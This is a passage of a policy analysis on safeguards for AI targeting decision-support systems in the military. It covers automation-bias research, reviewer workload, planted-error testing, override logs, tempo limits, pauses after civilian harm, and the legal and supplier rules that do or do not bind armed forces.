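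Even skilled people can be misled when a system is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists AI-generated scores for mammograms. When the scores were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to 20 per cent among the least experienced radiologists, and from 82 per cent to 46 per cent among the most experienced.

The order of lessons may also matter. Nourani and colleagues found that people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it too much, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underrated it. A course could show successes and failures together, in the proportions users will meet in the field. Staff would also need a new session whenever a supplier changes the model, because Duan and colleagues found that people carry trust over from one AI system to the next.

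Rotation is meant to counter tiredness and habit. The psychologist Norman Mackworth, who studied the work of British radar operators in the 1940s, found that people watching for faint, rare signals missed more of them after about half an hour. Reviewing target files is more varied than watching a radar screen, so reviewers may be able to work longer before they are replaced. Reviewers on loan from another command might also find it easier to refuse a target, because their careers would depend less on the officer who wants it approved. However, each handover takes time, and a newcomer may not know the area.

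Having enough reviewers gives each of them more time. In a study of 40 people, Cao and colleagues found that the AI's suggestion influenced people more when they had less time to decide, while a longer first look made them trust their own judgement more. The effect was weaker in a spatial-reasoning task than in one that involved estimating numbers. More time should therefore help, but how much probably depends on whether the analyst is tracing a convoy's route or estimating how many fighters are in a building.

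A force also needs people whose main job is to prevent civilian harm. The Pentagon cut posts of this kind before the war with Iran. People in these posts do most of their work, such as correcting no-strike lists, before an attack is urgent. The fall in civilian harm in Afghanistan after 2009 is only indirect evidence that such posts work, because commanders changed several orders at once.

### Testing, measuring and pausing

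Testing software in the conditions where it will be used addresses the loss of accuracy seen when Maven's models moved from Afghan dust to Philippine jungle. An analyst who needed two minutes to check whether a flag was correct could check a sample of 200 in less than seven hours. Estimating how many targets the software missed would require a second sample, of objects it did not flag. Khachatryan, in *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, wants every tool to undergo adversarial tests, in which testers try to make it fail, and wants developers to fix the faults before the tool enters service. Strong evidence shows that accuracy changes with conditions, but a test protects civilians only if commanders act on the result.

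A staff can measure how well its reviewers check the software by planting wrong recommendations among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers reject. Testing the software alone does not show this. Airport security already tests screeners this way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener reports them.

If a staff that reviews 1,000 targets a day adds ten planted errors, its work increases by 1 per cent. After five days the reviewers have seen 50 planted errors, and if they have caught 40, their true detection rate is probably between 67 and 89 per cent. The planted files should resemble the system's actual mistakes, such as a tidy entry for a barracks that closed years ago. The software must prevent any planted file from becoming a strike order. The staff should also plant some confirmed targets, because reviewers who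 reject everything would catch every error.

Planting errors could make reviewers more careful as well as test them. An analyst who knows that someone plants ten mistakes a day has more reason to examine the next file after a long run of correct ones. Kupfer and colleagues found that people who knew the AI might be wrong checked its recommendations more. It is not known whether the effect would last through months of night shifts.

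A log of overrides records when reviewers rejected the software's advice and why. Keeping one takes almost no time if the program fills in most of it. Khachatryan proposes making such records tamper-resistant and linking each stage of a system's life to a named person or team, so that investigators could trace a fault years later.

The number of overrides is hard to interpret without knowing which recommendations were wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations, reviewers who catch 40 of the 50 errors and wrongly reject 48 good targets override the software 88 times. Reviewers who rejected 88 recommendations at random would catch only four or five of the errors. Planting known errors among the recommendations and counting how many are caught would distinguish the two groups.

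Logs are also a weak way to make people careful. Kupfer and colleagues found that stressing people's responsibility did not significantly increase checking, and Romeo and Conti found no empirical support for accountability as a remedy for automation bias. A log could do harm if it required a written reason for rejections but not for approvals.

A tempo limit ties the number of targets to the capacity for review. If a commander decides that a fixed target needs 45 minutes of work, ten reviewers on duty at all times can handle 320 a day. To attack 1,000 in a day, he would need 32 on duty or have to start the reviews earlier. The limit therefore restrains a commander who lacks both reviewers and time, but one who has prepared can still attack as fast as he likes. Experiments on time pressure, such as Cao's, support the limit, though they did not involve targeting. They do not show whether 45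 minutes is the right figure, so a force would have to measure how many planted errors its reviewers catch at different speeds.

Brian Hudson's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) makes the most disruptive proposal, a mandatory pause after grave civilian harm. The idea comes from software engineering, where teams stop releasing new features once a service exceeds an agreed level of failure. Credible evidence of such harm would suspend the system in comparable missions and trigger an independent review and a public explanation. Hudson also notes that the ICRC has recommended retesting or suspending military AI when concerns arise about its reliability, safety or legality.

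A pause after a wrong strike would give staff time to learn from it before the next one. It could last days or weeks, and staff might meanwhile fall back on manual methods that are no more accurate. A narrower pause would disrupt operations less. After Minab, for example, the United States could have stopped attacking buildings whose entries were more than a year old until someone had looked at new images, while still attacking launchers that crews could see. Any reduction in civilian deaths would depend on what the review changed.

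### Which rules bind anyone

The duty to take feasible precautions may already require a force to use some of these safeguards, but it does not specify them. More specific texts either do not cover most decision-support software or are not legally binding.

| Text | Does it cover decision-support software? | Whom does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Law of war | Yes, when people use it to plan attacks | All parties to a conflict, through treaty or custom |
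| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Mostly not | Pentagon personnel |
| House committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill | It would | Nobody unless it becomes law |
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Yes | Nobody legally |
| UN Resolution 79/239 (2024) | Yes | Nobody legally |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Not so far | Nobody yet |

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), governs autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. The Pentagon defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The Patriot air-defence system should therefore fall under the directive even when a person decides to fire. A program that suggests a barracks as a target to a planner, who then sends an aircraft, mostly falls outside the directive because it is not a function of a weapon.

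A Department of Defense directive requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A weapon needs new approval if a change to its algorithms, targets or environment takes it outside the earlier approval. The directive sets no such requirement for a targeting model that a supplier retrains overnight for snowy conditions.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee wants to close this gap. The committee's draft would direct the Pentagon to set guidelines for systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, including target development and the choice of weapons. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change", which supports the reading that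 the current directive does not cover such software.

The Congressional Research Service (2026) dates the directive's latest update to January 2023. Since then, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* has ordered another update within 90 days and a review every year. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues that the update should cover AI that advises on steps before and after a weapon fires, as AI did in Iran. But the memorandum's stated purpose is to speed up the use of AI, so an update could satisfy it without adding any limit on targeting software. The Pentagon can also rewrite any requirement in the directive.

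The 2023 Political Declaration is an American initiative that nearly 60 states had endorsed by October 2024. It urges states to train the people who use military AI or approve its use, so that they understand its limits and can reduce the risk of automation bias, which it mentions by name. Kahn and colleagues quote the clause as evidence that governments take the problem seriously. The clause covers decision support but asks only for training, so a state could comply with a short course and still give its reviewers 20 seconds per target.

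The UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/239 in December 2024. According to Khachatryan, it affirms that the law of war applies to military AI systems at every stage, from design to use, and calls for safeguards to preserve human judgement and control. Resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so neither this one nor its successors bind states.

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the 128 member states decide by consensus and that the United States and Russia were among those opposed to the mandate. An expert group will instead draft an "international instrument"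 in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. The conference's Swiss president called this a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the outcome, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding text.

Even a binding text might not cover the software that proposes targets. Dorsey points out that the talks have dealt only with lethal autonomous weapons, and she quotes a working definition from November 2024 that is limited to systems able to engage a target without human intervention. The experts' draft of May 2025 included a measure to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias, but only for people who use such weapons, so it would not cover an analyst who approves a name from a list.

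### Limits set by suppliers

Companies can also restrict how armed forces use their models. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused, and on 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, but the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

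The restrictions in dispute did not concern software that recommends targets to people, so they would not have given reviewers more time or better evidence. A supplier that wanted such terms would now risk its contracts. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* explains that the White House memorandum requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

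### Whether an enemy could exploit the delay

Defenders of speed object that safeguards give an enemy something to exploit. If Iran knew that US forces needed a second image before striking a launcher, its crews could fire and leave before the image arrived. If forces had to suspend a targeting system after grave civilian harm, an enemy could invent casualties or place launchers beside schools in the hope that strikes would kill civilians. An opponent without such rules would be free to fire first. Bill Bender, a retired general who was the US Air Force's chief information officer, favours oversight by Congress but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it will be hard to loosen restrictions quickly enough as the technology improves.

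Most of the safeguards can be used when time is not short. The table shows how some of them apply to three kinds of target.

| Safeguard | Barracks on a planned list | Mobile launcher | Missile heading for a ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing beforehand | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Age and source of each record | Yes | Yes, for the latest sighting | Little use |
| Operator answers first | Yes | Yes, if a quick look is enough | No |
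| Second source | Yes, from a new image if necessary | Only if one is already available | Only from sensors already linked |
| Planted errors | During normal work | Mainly in exercises | Only in exercises |

Reviewers can do nearly all the work on fixed targets, such as the barracks, before the war. Reviewing 1,000 fixed targets at 45 minutes each takes 750 hours, which four people working eight-hour days could have finished during the 30-day build-up around Iran.

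Khachatryan proposes a similar division. Defensive systems could act on authority given in advance, but only within fixed limits of place and time. Urgent attacks would need quick but explicit human approval, and strikes with grave consequences would always receive full review. When a system's data were uncertain, it would fall back to surveillance.

The objection still holds for mobile targets, especially in a war against an enemy as capable as China, where staff might face hundreds of launchers in an hour. A second-source rule without exceptions would be a mistake there. Commanders could allow an exception for targets that are likely to move or fire, and have the software log each use so they could see if staff began to invoke it for factories.

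Measuring how many errors reviewers catch can also address Bender's worry about restrictions that outlast their purpose. Suppose reviewers catch 80 per cent of planted errors at 45 minutes per file, and a new version of the software lets them catch the same share in 20 minutes. The commander could then raise the daily limit for ten reviewers from 320 targets to 720 without lowering the detection rate. If the rate fell to 50 per cent at the faster pace, he would have a reason to keep the old limit.
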